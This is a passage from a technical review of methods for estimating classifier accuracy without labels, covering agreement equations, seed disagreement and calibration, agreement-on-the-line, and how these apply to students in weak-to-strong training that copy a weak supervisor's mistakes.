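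In their main test on real data, Jaffe and colleagues used 19,000 recordings of possible gamma rays and trained each of ten classifiers on its own random sample of 200. They reported that a vote weighted by their estimates did about two points better than Parisi and colleagues' vote, but they did not report the error of the estimates themselves. Because each classifier had its own training sample, their mistakes are also more likely to be independent than those of students all trained on the same weak labels.

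Medical researchers have a similar problem when there is no perfect test to check a diagnostic test against. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes one method that applies the same tests to several populations and assumes that each test is equally accurate in all of them. For language models, the populations would be different sets of questions, but a model's accuracy usually changes with the difficulty of the questions. The method also assumes that the test results are conditionally independent.

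*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applies the idea to a single model. It divides each input into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true answer. The model's score for each possible answer must be a sum of contributions from the three views, which serve as the three classifiers. Averages of products of these contributions give the mean score that each view assigns to each answer when a particular answer is true, and the expected loss follows from these means. Two views aren't enough for an exact estimate. The test data can be very different from the training data, and the loss can be continuous, such as the log loss used to train classifiers.

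Steinhardt and Liang tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They combined pixels from three images of the same digit so that the assumption of three independent views would hold by construction. Their estimates of the loss of a classifier trained on such images stayed accurate even as they dimmed the test images more and more unevenly. Because the images were built to satisfy the assumption, the test supports the mathematics but can't show how often natural inputs have three independent views. Steinhardt and Liang call this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and they left open whether estimation is still possible when the views are partly dependent.

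### Allowing for shared mistakes

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), kept the agreement equations but gave up independence. For $N$ models, their unknowns are each model's error rate and the rate at which each group of models errs together, which makes $2^N - 1$ unknowns. The agreement rates supply only $2^N - N - 1$ equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. They choose the one closest to independence by minimizing

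$$\sum_{|A| \ge 2}\Big(e_A - \prod_{i \in A} e_i\Big)^2,$$

where $e_A$ is the share of inputs on which every model in the group $A$ is wrong.

Platanios and colleagues first tested their method on four classifiers from NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages. Each classifier decided whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as rivers, using different evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the verbs that appeared near it. Across 15 categories, the estimated error rates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, and the estimated order of the four classifiers was always correct. When they assumed that the classifiers' errors were independent and used only three of the classifiers, the average error was 2.82 points, and some estimated error rates fell outside the possible range of 0% to 50%. The better result with four classifiers may be partly due to the fourth, which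 was the only one that used spelling.

On average, two NELL classifiers erred together about nine times as often as independence would predict. But in three of the five categories that the study plots, all the error rates were below 10%. If two models are each wrong 3% of the time, even a ninefold increase in shared mistakes affects less than 1% of questions, so it has little effect on agreement. In a second test, classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two passages from a novel someone was reading. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight.

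With only three models, the method can't correct for dependence. The independent solution fits all the agreement rates and involves no dependence, so the method must choose it whenever the resulting accuracies are between 50% and 100%. It would again estimate 86% for the supervisor and 97% for each of two seeds of A. Adding students might produce conflicting equations that reveal some dependence, but it might not. In the illustration with random departures from the supervisor, the independent solution would fit any number of students, and the method would estimate 90% for all of them.

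*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that the agreement equations cannot determine the correlation between two models' errors, because it is a separate unknown from their error rates. Choosing the least dependent solution is therefore also an assumption, reasonable for classifiers that rely on different evidence but poor for students of the same supervisor. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) later replaced the agreement equations with a probabilistic model and again reported estimates within a few percent of the truth on two datasets. The 2017 paper adds logical constraints between categories.

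Another repair is to solve many groups of three and take the median. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) estimates each model's accuracy with every possible pair of partners. Groups that contain dependent models tend to give more extreme estimates, so taking the median can filter them out if they are a minority. The paper proves that, with $N$ models each dependent on at most one other, enough unlabeled data removes the bias if $N > 5$ and fewer than $(N-1)(N-2)/4$ pairs are dependent. For ten models, the limit is 17 of the 45 pairs. Among ten students of one supervisor, all 45 pairs may be dependent, in which case the median will be wrong too. The paper says its approach can't recover a model's accuracy unless the model belongs to an independent group of three.

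A user might treat all the supervisor's students as one group, much like the cartel that Parisi and colleagues studied. A cartel's members try to predict a shared target instead of the truth, and their errors around that target are independent. If the other classifiers are independent, the table of covariances has rank two instead of one, which could alert a user to the cartel. Parisi and colleagues also report that a vote weighted by the leading eigenvector is robust to a small cartel. In weak-to-strong training, the target is the weak labels, and the cartel may include every available model. If it does, the table has rank one again, and the method ranks students by how well they reproduce the weak labels.

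Grouping can help if the user has models from outside the family. Suppose two outside models are each 75% accurate, and their mistakes are independent of the students' and of each other's. Student A agrees with each of them on 65% of questions and student B on 61%, while the outside models agree with each other on 62.5%. Solving for each student separately gives the correct 80% and 72%. If the outside models share some mistakes and agree on 72.5%, the estimates drop to 72% and 66%. The order is still correct because this extra agreement lowers both students' estimates in the same way.

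Using the same pair of outside models for all students may therefore give a useful ranking even when the accuracy estimates themselves are wrong. This still requires the outside models' mistakes to be independent of the students' mistakes, but models from different developers often give the same wrong answers.

Steinhardt and Liang allow a finer grouping, in which the views can depend on each other as long as they are independent given a hidden variable more detailed than the true answer, such as which of several ways a 4 is written. A natural choice here would be the combination of the true answer and the supervisor's answer, which has four values. Two students might well be independent given both. But a yes or no from each student can't separate four groups, so the user would need richer outputs, such as probabilities.

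The user would also have to work out each group's true answer. Because both students repeat most of the supervisor's mistakes, a group of questions on which the supervisor wrongly says yes will look like a group whose true answer is yes. Even with finer groups, the user would still need some outside evidence about which answers are right.

### What a few trusted labels add

Chen and colleagues also analyzed why wrongly assuming independence does more damage without labels. They studied systems that combine the votes of several sources to label a dataset. With labels, a user can estimate each source's accuracy by comparing its votes with the truth, so dependence between sources doesn't affect the estimate. Without labels, the estimate comes from the agreement between sources, and dependence causes a bias that more unlabeled data can't remove. Their bound on this bias grows with the strength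 of the dependence and with the number of dependent pairs relative to the number of sources. Dependence also does some harm when the system combines the votes, with or without labels.

If the independence assumption is correct, a labeled example is worth a fixed number of unlabeled ones, fewer than five in their simulations. If the assumption is wrong, their bounds imply that this number grows with the amount of unlabeled data, because each additional unlabeled example adds less.

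They checked this on 40,000 film reviews, using simple rules that voted according to the positive or negative words in a review. They measured the quality of the labels with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Estimating the rules' accuracies from unlabeled reviews gave an F1 of 64.8, and taking medians raised it to 68.1. Using the true labels of all 40,000 reviews gave 71.8, so the medians closed almost half the gap. Using 40 labeled reviews gave 64.7, about the same as using 40,000 unlabeled reviews without medians. Using 120 labeled reviews gave 68.9, which was higher than the unlabeled estimate with medians. With at least 80 labeled reviews, combining the labeled and unlabeled estimates worked better than using either alone.

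*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) introduces semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), which uses both kinds of data from the start. For each possible true answer, SSME fits a joint distribution of the probabilities that all the classifiers give to an example, without assuming that the classifiers are independent. It alternates between estimating how likely each answer is for the unlabeled examples and refitting the distributions, while labeled examples keep their true answers. It then draws answers according to these estimates and scores the classifiers against the drawn answers.

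With 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled examples, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 points on average across five yes-or-no tasks, compared with 3.4 points for the closest alternative. Its error was 5.6 times smaller than the error from the labels alone when there were 20 labels, but only 1.6 times smaller when there were 100. Some of the tasks make accuracy look easier to estimate than it usually is. In one, predicting whether patients would soon return to an emergency department, only 3% of patients did, and all nine classifiers were 97.7% accurate.

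Several of the classifier sets are relevant to weak-to-strong training because they included models that differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between classifiers ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 across the sets, and was highest for predicting hospital admission, where the set consisted of three types of model with three seeds each. On that task, the Dawid–Skene method's error in estimating accuracy was so large that Shanmugam and colleagues left it off their chart. This is only one task, but the result is what one would expect if the method counts agreement between near-copies as accuracy.

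None of these sets included models trained on a weaker model's answers, and SSME may work less well on those. It first guesses each unlabeled answer from the classifiers' average probability, so if they have all learned the supervisor's mistakes, the guesses will contain those mistakes. The 20 trusted labels then have to correct the guesses, even though each of the 1,000 unlabeled examples counts as much as a labeled one. About five of the 20 labels would reveal a mistake that student B copied, but whether five is enough would depend on how B's confidence differs between copied mistakes and right answers.

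For students A and B, a user might get better accuracy estimates from 20 trusted labels, drawn at random from the real task, than from the unlabeled questions. The standard error with 20 labels is about 9 points for A and 10 for B. These errors are large, but smaller than the three-model formula's errors of 17 and 27 points, which more unlabeled questions wouldn't reduce. If B's corrections and new errors are again all among A's, A would score higher than B on the 20 questions about 77% of the time, tie 17% of the time and score lower 6% of the time. The formula would rank B above A every time, apart from sampling noise.

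These labels have to come from the questions on which the user wants to know the students' accuracy. SSME also assumes that its labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution, and Shanmugam and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as future work. A user who only has trusted labels for easier questions doesn't meet this condition.

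## Disagreement between training runs as an estimate of error

When a user applies the three-model formula to a supervisor and two seeds of one student, the student's estimated accuracy depends only on how often the two seeds agree. A simpler estimator uses this agreement rate directly, taking the share of inputs on which two runs disagree as the error rate of each run. If two runs differ on 15% of questions, each has an estimated error rate of 15%.

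The rate at which two runs disagree need not match their error rate. Two runs that are each wrong on 15% of questions could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely separate mistakes and disagree on 30%. But in experiments with image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, disagreement was often close to the error rate. Calibration turned out to explain the match, and training on weak labels is likely to make calibration worse.

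### The original experiments

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate random subsets of the same dataset. On new inputs, the two classifiers agreed about as often as either was right. This held approximately for neural networks and kernel methods on small photographs, and for decision trees on 92 other tasks. It also held for inaccurate classifiers. Two classifiers that are each right half the time on a ten-class task would agree on only about 28% of inputs if their errors were independent, but such pairs agreed on about half.

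*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two runs could even share their training data. Its experiments mostly used ResNet18, a standard image network of the time, trained until it fitted every training label. The table shows the paper's averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

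| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

With separate training data, disagreement overstated the error by 1 or 2 points. With shared data, it understated the error by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9 on CIFAR-100. The understatement is surprisingly small, since one might expect two networks trained on the same images to agree on nearly everything.

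Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between networks with different widths, learning rates and batch sizes. For runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in data order, a linear fit on disagreement explained 94% of the variation in error. Some of this fit came from mixing networks trained with and without augmented (randomly altered) images, and within either group the figure was about 73%. A single pair of runs was usually enough for a rough estimate. In one test that estimate was off by about 11% of the error rate, and averaging four pairs reduced this to about 3%.

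### Why disagreement can equal error

Imagine repeating the training many times, and let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs that answer $k$ on input $x$. Two runs picked at random both answer $k$ with probability $q_k(x)^2$, so they agree with probability $\sum_k q_k(x)^2$. A single run is right with probability $q_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true answer. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\text{disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \sum_k q_k(x)^2\Big], \qquad \text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - q_y(x)\big].$$

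Only the error depends on the true answer. The two are equal if the collection of runs, called an ensemble, is calibrated. Here that means that among inputs on which a share $q$ of the runs answer $k$, the true answer is $k$ a fraction $q$ of the time. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q_y] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k\,\mathbf{1}\{y=k\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k\,P(y=k \mid q_k)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k^2\Big].$$

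The first step picks out the term for the true answer, the second averages over inputs with the same $q_k$, and the third uses calibration. In a calibrated ensemble, one run's answer is as likely to match the true answer as it is to match another run's.

The table compares two ensembles whose runs disagree equally often.

| Illustration, out of 100 yes-or-no questions | Calibrated | Overconfident |
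|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all runs agree | 60 | 60 |
| Shared answer is right | 60 | 50 |
| Questions on which runs split 75% to 25% | 40 | 40 |
| Majority answer is right | 30 | 24 |
| Expected disagreement | 15 | 15 |
| Expected error | 15 | 28 |

Two runs disagree on a split question with probability $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.375$, which gives 15 disagreements over 40 questions. In the calibrated ensemble, a run is wrong on a quarter of the 30 questions where the majority is right and on three quarters of the 10 where the majority is wrong, which gives 15 errors. In the overconfident ensemble, the same calculation gives 18 errors on the split questions, and every run is also wrong on 10 of the unanimous ones.

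For yes-or-no questions, the gap has a simple form. If a share $p$ of the runs give the more common answer, and that answer is right a fraction $r$ of the time, then

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (p - r)(2p - 1).$$

Overconfidence ($p$ greater than $r$) therefore makes disagreement underestimate error most where all the runs agree, and almost not at all where they are evenly split. In the table, 10 of the 13 missing errors come from the unanimous questions. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others, so disagreement may equal error even when an ensemble isn't calibrated.

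Two runs that are each wrong on a share $e$ of yes-or-no questions, and both wrong on a share $e_{12}$, disagree on a share $2(e - e_{12})$, so disagreement equals the error rate only if each run shares half its mistakes with the other. If their errors were independent, two runs that are 80% accurate would share only a fifth of their mistakes and disagree on 32% of questions. Estimating error from seed disagreement therefore allows for more shared error than the three-model formula does, but it still assumes a particular amount.

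Nakkiran and Bansal found that the disagreement rate matched the error rate only on average across inputs. On some inputs, runs disagreed more often than they were wrong, and on others less often. This ruled out a simpler explanation of the match, in which every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones, because disagreement would then equal error on every input.

### The Kirsch–Gal objection

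Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof and argued that the result is less useful than it looks. The quantity $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$ is the error rate an ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that a model's predicted error is right when its probabilities are right. It doesn't require separate training runs, because two answers sampled from one model's probabilities would work as well.

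In practice, someone has to check the calibration on the data in question. This takes labels, and a user with those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the critique. They suggested that calibration might be safe to assume when the test data resemble the training data, but they had no theory of when it holds.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, started with the test images on which the networks disagreed least, and gradually added images with more disagreement. Three measures of calibration error increased as they added these images. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source to the same ten classes. The assumption therefore becomes less reliable as disagreement rises, which is when a user would most want to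 know the error.

Jiang and colleagues' own experiments show that the estimate can fail badly. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, trained each one further on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches), and tested it on all four.

| Trained on → tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons → cartoons | 3% | 4% |
| Cartoons → art | 26% | 25% |
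| Sketches → photographs | 52% | 29% |
| Photographs → cartoons | 67% | 21% |
| Photographs → sketches | 72% | 25% |

Disagreement understated the error in 11 of the 12 combinations where the style changed, but by more than 20 points in only three. In those three, the networks had learned the same wrong answers. Networks that were wrong on 67% of cartoons disagreed less than networks that were wrong on 26% of art, so disagreement also ranked these two cases in the wrong order.

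Kirsch and Gal's experiment still supports part of the original claim. Test error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement even after they included the more contested images. The line was offset from equality, so disagreement gave the wrong error rate but still showed where errors were more common. However, they plotted a single ensemble over a growing set of images, which doesn't show that the offset would be the same for two students trained by different methods. A user would need it to be the same to compare the students by their disagreement.

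### Students trained on the same weak labels

The proof works for any set of labels, including wrong ones. If $y$ is the weak label instead of the true answer, the proof shows that an ensemble calibrated to the weak labels has seed disagreement equal to the rate at which it differs from those labels on new inputs. A student that fits its supervisor closely may well be calibrated in this sense, and its seed disagreement would then measure how well it predicts the supervisor.

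An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal shows that classifiers can reproduce patterns of wrong labels on new images. They relabeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but marked 30% of the cats as objects. A network that fitted all these labels classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, but classified other animals mostly correctly. In a similar experiment, they varied the mislabeled share of one class from 0 to 100%, and the network's errors on that class rose roughly in proportion.

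Their preliminary results also suggest that errors of this kind vary from run to run, so each new run has about a 30% chance of getting any particular cat wrong. Two such runs would disagree on $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 42%, of cats. The next table applies this calculation to other rates of mislabeling.

| Illustration: share of a class mislabeled | True error on that class | Disagreement between runs |
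|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A disagreement of 18% could thus mean an error rate of 10% or 90%. The last row describes a systematic supervisor, which mislabels every example of some recognizable kind. Every training run learns the same rule, so the error produces no disagreement.

Random mistakes in the weak labels do cause some disagreement between seeds. If all the seeds train on identical labels, though, they disagree less than the table shows, because they see the same examples mislabeled. The amount of disagreement also depends on how long the student trains. Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks reproduced less of the label noise on test images early in training, before they had fitted the noise in the training images. If training stops early, the seeds might therefore disagree little because they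 have ignored the random noise, which would be a good sign, or because they have all learned the same systematic errors.

Students A and B both copy many of their supervisor's mistakes, and every seed may copy the same ones:

| Illustration, out of 100 questions | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed disagreement | 5 | 2 |
| True error | 20 | 28 |
| Mistakes shared by two seeds | 17.5 | 27 |
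| Supervisor errors copied | 17 | 27 |
| Departures from the weak labels | 16 | 4 |

The error estimate is 15 points too low for A and 26 points too low for B, and it ranks B first. It is correct only if two seeds share half their mistakes, but two seeds of A share seven eighths of theirs and two seeds of B share nearly all. If every seed copies the same supervisor errors, the seeds disagree only on the few new errors they add. B's seeds disagree less mainly because they copied their supervisor more faithfully.

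Seed disagreement is also lower than the rate of departure from the weak labels, by 11 points for A and 2 for B. A user can measure this gap without true answers. It implies that most departures are the same in both seeds, 13.5 of A's 16 points and 3 of B's 4. The students have therefore learned something consistently different from the supervisor's answers, though this comparison can't show whether it is right.

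Some students have no seed disagreement. The linear students that Li and Cai study are completely determined by their training labels and settings, so two runs on the same weak labels are identical. In their counterexample, one student is much worse than the other, but both would show zero disagreement between runs. Fine-tuned language models can vary between seeds, but every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Shared pretraining needn't make the estimate inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues found disagreement close to error in many pretrained networks whose runs differed only in the last layer's starting weights, the order of the data and the image augmentation, but they trained those networks on correct labels.

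No published work seems to test directly whether disagreement equals error in weak-to-strong training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) may contain the closest recent experiment, but it studies variation between supervisors instead of between seeds of a student. Researchers could run a direct test fairly simply by training several students on the same weak labels with different seeds. They could then compare the students' disagreement with their error against correct labels and with their rate of departure from the weak labels. If the argument above is right, disagreement should be closer to the departure rate than to the error rate for students that fit the weak labels closely. The argument does not imply this for students whose training is stopped early.

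### Varying the data, the supervisor or the base model

Jiang and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on what makes the runs differ. A user could vary more than the seed, and the equality would still hold if the resulting ensemble were calibrated to the truth. Disagreement would then estimate the average error of students trained this way, which may differ from the error of the one the user wants to deploy.

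Varying the training data is the easiest change. On CIFAR-100, disagreement underestimated error by about 9 points when the runs shared training data, but overestimated it by less than 2 points when each run had its own. In weak-to-strong training, using separate data needn't leave either student with less of it, because the supervisor can label as many new inputs as the user has. The two students' labels would then contain different random mistakes, so the students might disagree more where those mistakes had influenced them. But the supervisor would make the same systematic mistakes in both sets, and both students could learn them.

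Using several supervisors can reveal some of these mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* describes fine-tuning several copies of a weak model on separate sets of correct labels and combining their predictions to supervise a student. Students trained on the combined predictions did better than students of the individual supervisors, mainly because of lower variance, according to the study. Some of each supervisor's mistakes must therefore have depended on which examples it was trained on. Students of different supervisors would probably disagree about some of those mistakes.

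*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) explains when such mistakes are harmless. Suppose a supervisor identifies a car's brand from its design, while the student relies on the logo. Errors the supervisor picked up from noise in its own training labels are related to the design but almost unrelated to the logo, so to the student they look like random label noise. In the study's theory, the student error they cause shrinks in proportion to $d_s/N$, where $N$ is the number of weak labels and $d_s$ measures the complexity of the features the student uses. With enough weak labels, these errors disappear from the student, along with any disagreement they caused. The errors that remain are more likely to be ones the student can represent and several supervisors share.

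Supervisors fine-tuned from the same weak model may share many such errors, and comparing their students won't reveal those errors. Using different base models for the students would add more variety than changing the seed, but it wouldn't remove the errors models share from pretraining.

### What disagreement can still show

High disagreement is evidence of error even without calibration. When two runs give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two runs that disagree on 40% of questions must therefore have an average error of at least 20%. For students A and B, the same rule gives minimum errors of only 2.5% and 1%. With many runs, the average error is at least the share of runs that don't give the most common answer, averaged over questions. This bound requires no labels and no assumptions about the supervisor, but it can't show that a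 student is accurate.

Seed disagreement can also show which answers are unstable. Two seeds of A differ on 5 questions, and on each of these one seed is right and the other wrong. An answer from one seed is therefore wrong half the time on these questions, compared with about 18% on the 95 where the seeds agree. For B, the figures are 50% and about 28%. A user with a few trusted labels or some time for human review might reasonably start with the unstable answers. But this would catch few mistakes, since on average a single seed of A makes only 2.5 of its 20 mistakes on the unstable questions, and a single seed of B makes 1 of its 28.

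A majority vote over many seeds can remove some unstable errors. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles were much less likely than single networks to reproduce random label noise. If each run has a 30% chance of getting any given cat wrong, a vote over enough runs would classify nearly all the cats correctly, but if the chance is 70%, it would get nearly all of them wrong. Two large ensembles would hardly ever disagree in either case, so a user who deploys a majority vote can't estimate its error from how often two such votes disagree.

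## Agreement-on-the-line and the need for varied models

Models from two training runs can agree far more often than they are right, so their agreement rate may be a poor estimate of accuracy. But a user with correct answers for one dataset can measure how far agreement and accuracy differ there. When models move from familiar to unfamiliar data, their agreement often falls in the same way as their accuracy. This pattern, called agreement-on-the-line, lets the user apply the measurement to a second dataset that has no answers.

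Estimates based on agreement-on-the-line have been accurate for many image classifiers trained from scratch on correct labels. Weak-to-strong students are harder because they usually start from a pretrained model and change little in training, so different runs may be too similar. The user may also lack correct answers for the familiar data.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of thousands of models, mostly image classifiers. In one comparison, they trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. The models did worse on the newer photographs, but their ID accuracy predicted their OOD accuracy almost exactly. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to deep networks. Changing a model's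 size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the same line.

The relationship is closest to a straight line after a probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, so the transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b.$$

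Suppose the slope $a$ is 0.8 and the intercept $b$ is −0.2. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a transformed ID accuracy of 1.2816. On the line, its transformed OOD accuracy is $0.8 \times 1.2816 - 0.2 = 0.8253$, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 79.5%.

Miller and colleagues showed how such a line could arise in a simple model. The inputs form two round Gaussian clouds, one per class, with centers at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

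$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|\theta\|}\right).$$

If moving to the OOD data multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, the transformed accuracy of every linear classifier is multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$, so all the classifiers lie on one line. The centers may also shift in a random direction, but this has little effect when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$. The direction of the shift must be independent of what the classifiers have learned, because an adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that moved them off the line.

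On some real datasets, models' ID and OOD accuracies don't fall on a line. Camelyon17 tests whether models trained on tissue images from some hospitals can detect tumors in images from another. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

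Even where a line exists, finding its slope and intercept this way takes OOD labels.

### Agreement on the same line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line without OOD labels. They plotted the agreement rate of each pair of neural networks on OOD data against the pair's rate on ID data, again after the probit transform. The agreement rates followed a line where the accuracies did, with almost the same slope and intercept, but not where the accuracies didn't.

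On CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 80.6% and the agreement line gives 81.4%. The match was worse on CIFAR-10.2, where the two lines give 75.7% and 80.2%.

Agreement-on-the-line doesn't follow from the theorem about seed disagreement, which equates agreement with accuracy for a calibrated collection of runs. Baek and colleagues compared networks with different architectures, whose agreement and accuracy often differed, but the two changed in the same way between datasets. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and nearest neighbors, agreement sometimes followed a line, but generally not the same line as accuracy.

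The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labeled ID data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the unlabeled OOD data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a line to them by least squares.
4. Use the slope and intercept of this line to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

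If the slope is positive, ALine-S always ranks models by their ID accuracy. The unlabeled data affect the estimated accuracies and can show whether a line exists, but they can't change the ranking.

ALine-D also uses each pair's own OOD agreement. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the transformed ID and OOD accuracies of model $i$, and let $c_{ij}$ and $c'_{ij}$ be the ID and OOD agreement rates of models $i$ and $j$. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept and leaves

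$$\frac{t_i+t_j}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(c'_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{s_i+s_j}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(c_{ij})\right).$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the pair's accuracy and its agreement on ID data. ALine-D assumes that the OOD gap is $a$ times as large. Everything on the right-hand side can be measured or estimated, so each pair gives one equation. If $r_{ij}$ is the right-hand side for models $i$ and $j$, then three models give $t_1 = r_{12} + r_{13} - r_{23}$, and swapping the indices gives $t_2$ and $t_3$. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D finds the best fit by least squares.

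The solution resembles the three-model formula for independent classifiers, but ALine-D doesn't need the models' mistakes to be independent. It uses ID labels to measure how much shared mistakes inflate agreement. Suppose a user has correct answers to the 100 questions in the illustration, on which two seeds of student A are each 80% accurate and agree 95% of the time. On a harder set without answers, the seeds agree 86.8% of the time. With a slope of 0.8, ALine-D estimates their accuracy there at 68.2%, whereas using the agreement rate as the estimate would give 86.8%. ALine-D's estimate is lower because it accounts for the seeds having agreed much more often than they were right on the first set.

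### Early results on image classifiers

The table shows the average error of the estimates in Baek and colleagues' experiments, in percentage points of OOD accuracy. The next section explains the two confidence methods.

| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
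| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

Where the linear relationship held, ALine-D was off by between 0.3 and 4 points. Thresholded confidence was often nearly as good, and it did better on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of ImageNet, with an error of 1.14 points against ALine-D's 2.06. However, its estimates were worse for models with low OOD accuracy, while ALine-D worked about equally well for good and bad models. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where there was no close linear relationship, ALine-D's error rose to about 5 points.

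ALine-D needs at least three models. In a small test, Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 were enough for good estimates where agreement-on-the-line held. They also tried checkpoints from a single training run instead of separately trained models, which took much less compute. The average estimation error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with separate models. The networks had trained from scratch for many epochs, so their predictions had changed a great deal between the first checkpoint and the last.

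### Lightly fine-tuned models

*Agreement-on-the-line* depends on models disagreeing more on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as their accuracy falls. Models trained only briefly from the same pretrained weights may keep giving the same answers, including the same wrong ones. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether the pattern holds for foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks.

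The study fine-tuned many copies of one model, varying one source of randomness at a time. In one set, the copies differed in the starting weights of the output head, the new final layer that turns the model's internal features into an answer. In another, they saw the training data in different orders. In a third, each copy trained on its own random 10% of the data. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so a 15% error on a true accuracy of 60% is 9 percentage points.

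| What differed between runs | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10C) | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output head | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the data | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Subset of the data | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

For the image tasks, the study trained only an output head on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. For the text tasks, it updated all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Only random heads reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line.

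Changing the order or the subset gave agreement lines close to the diagonal, meaning the runs agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data. A line on the diagonal has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so ALine-S would estimate no drop in accuracy. In the earlier example, it would give 90% instead of 79.5%.

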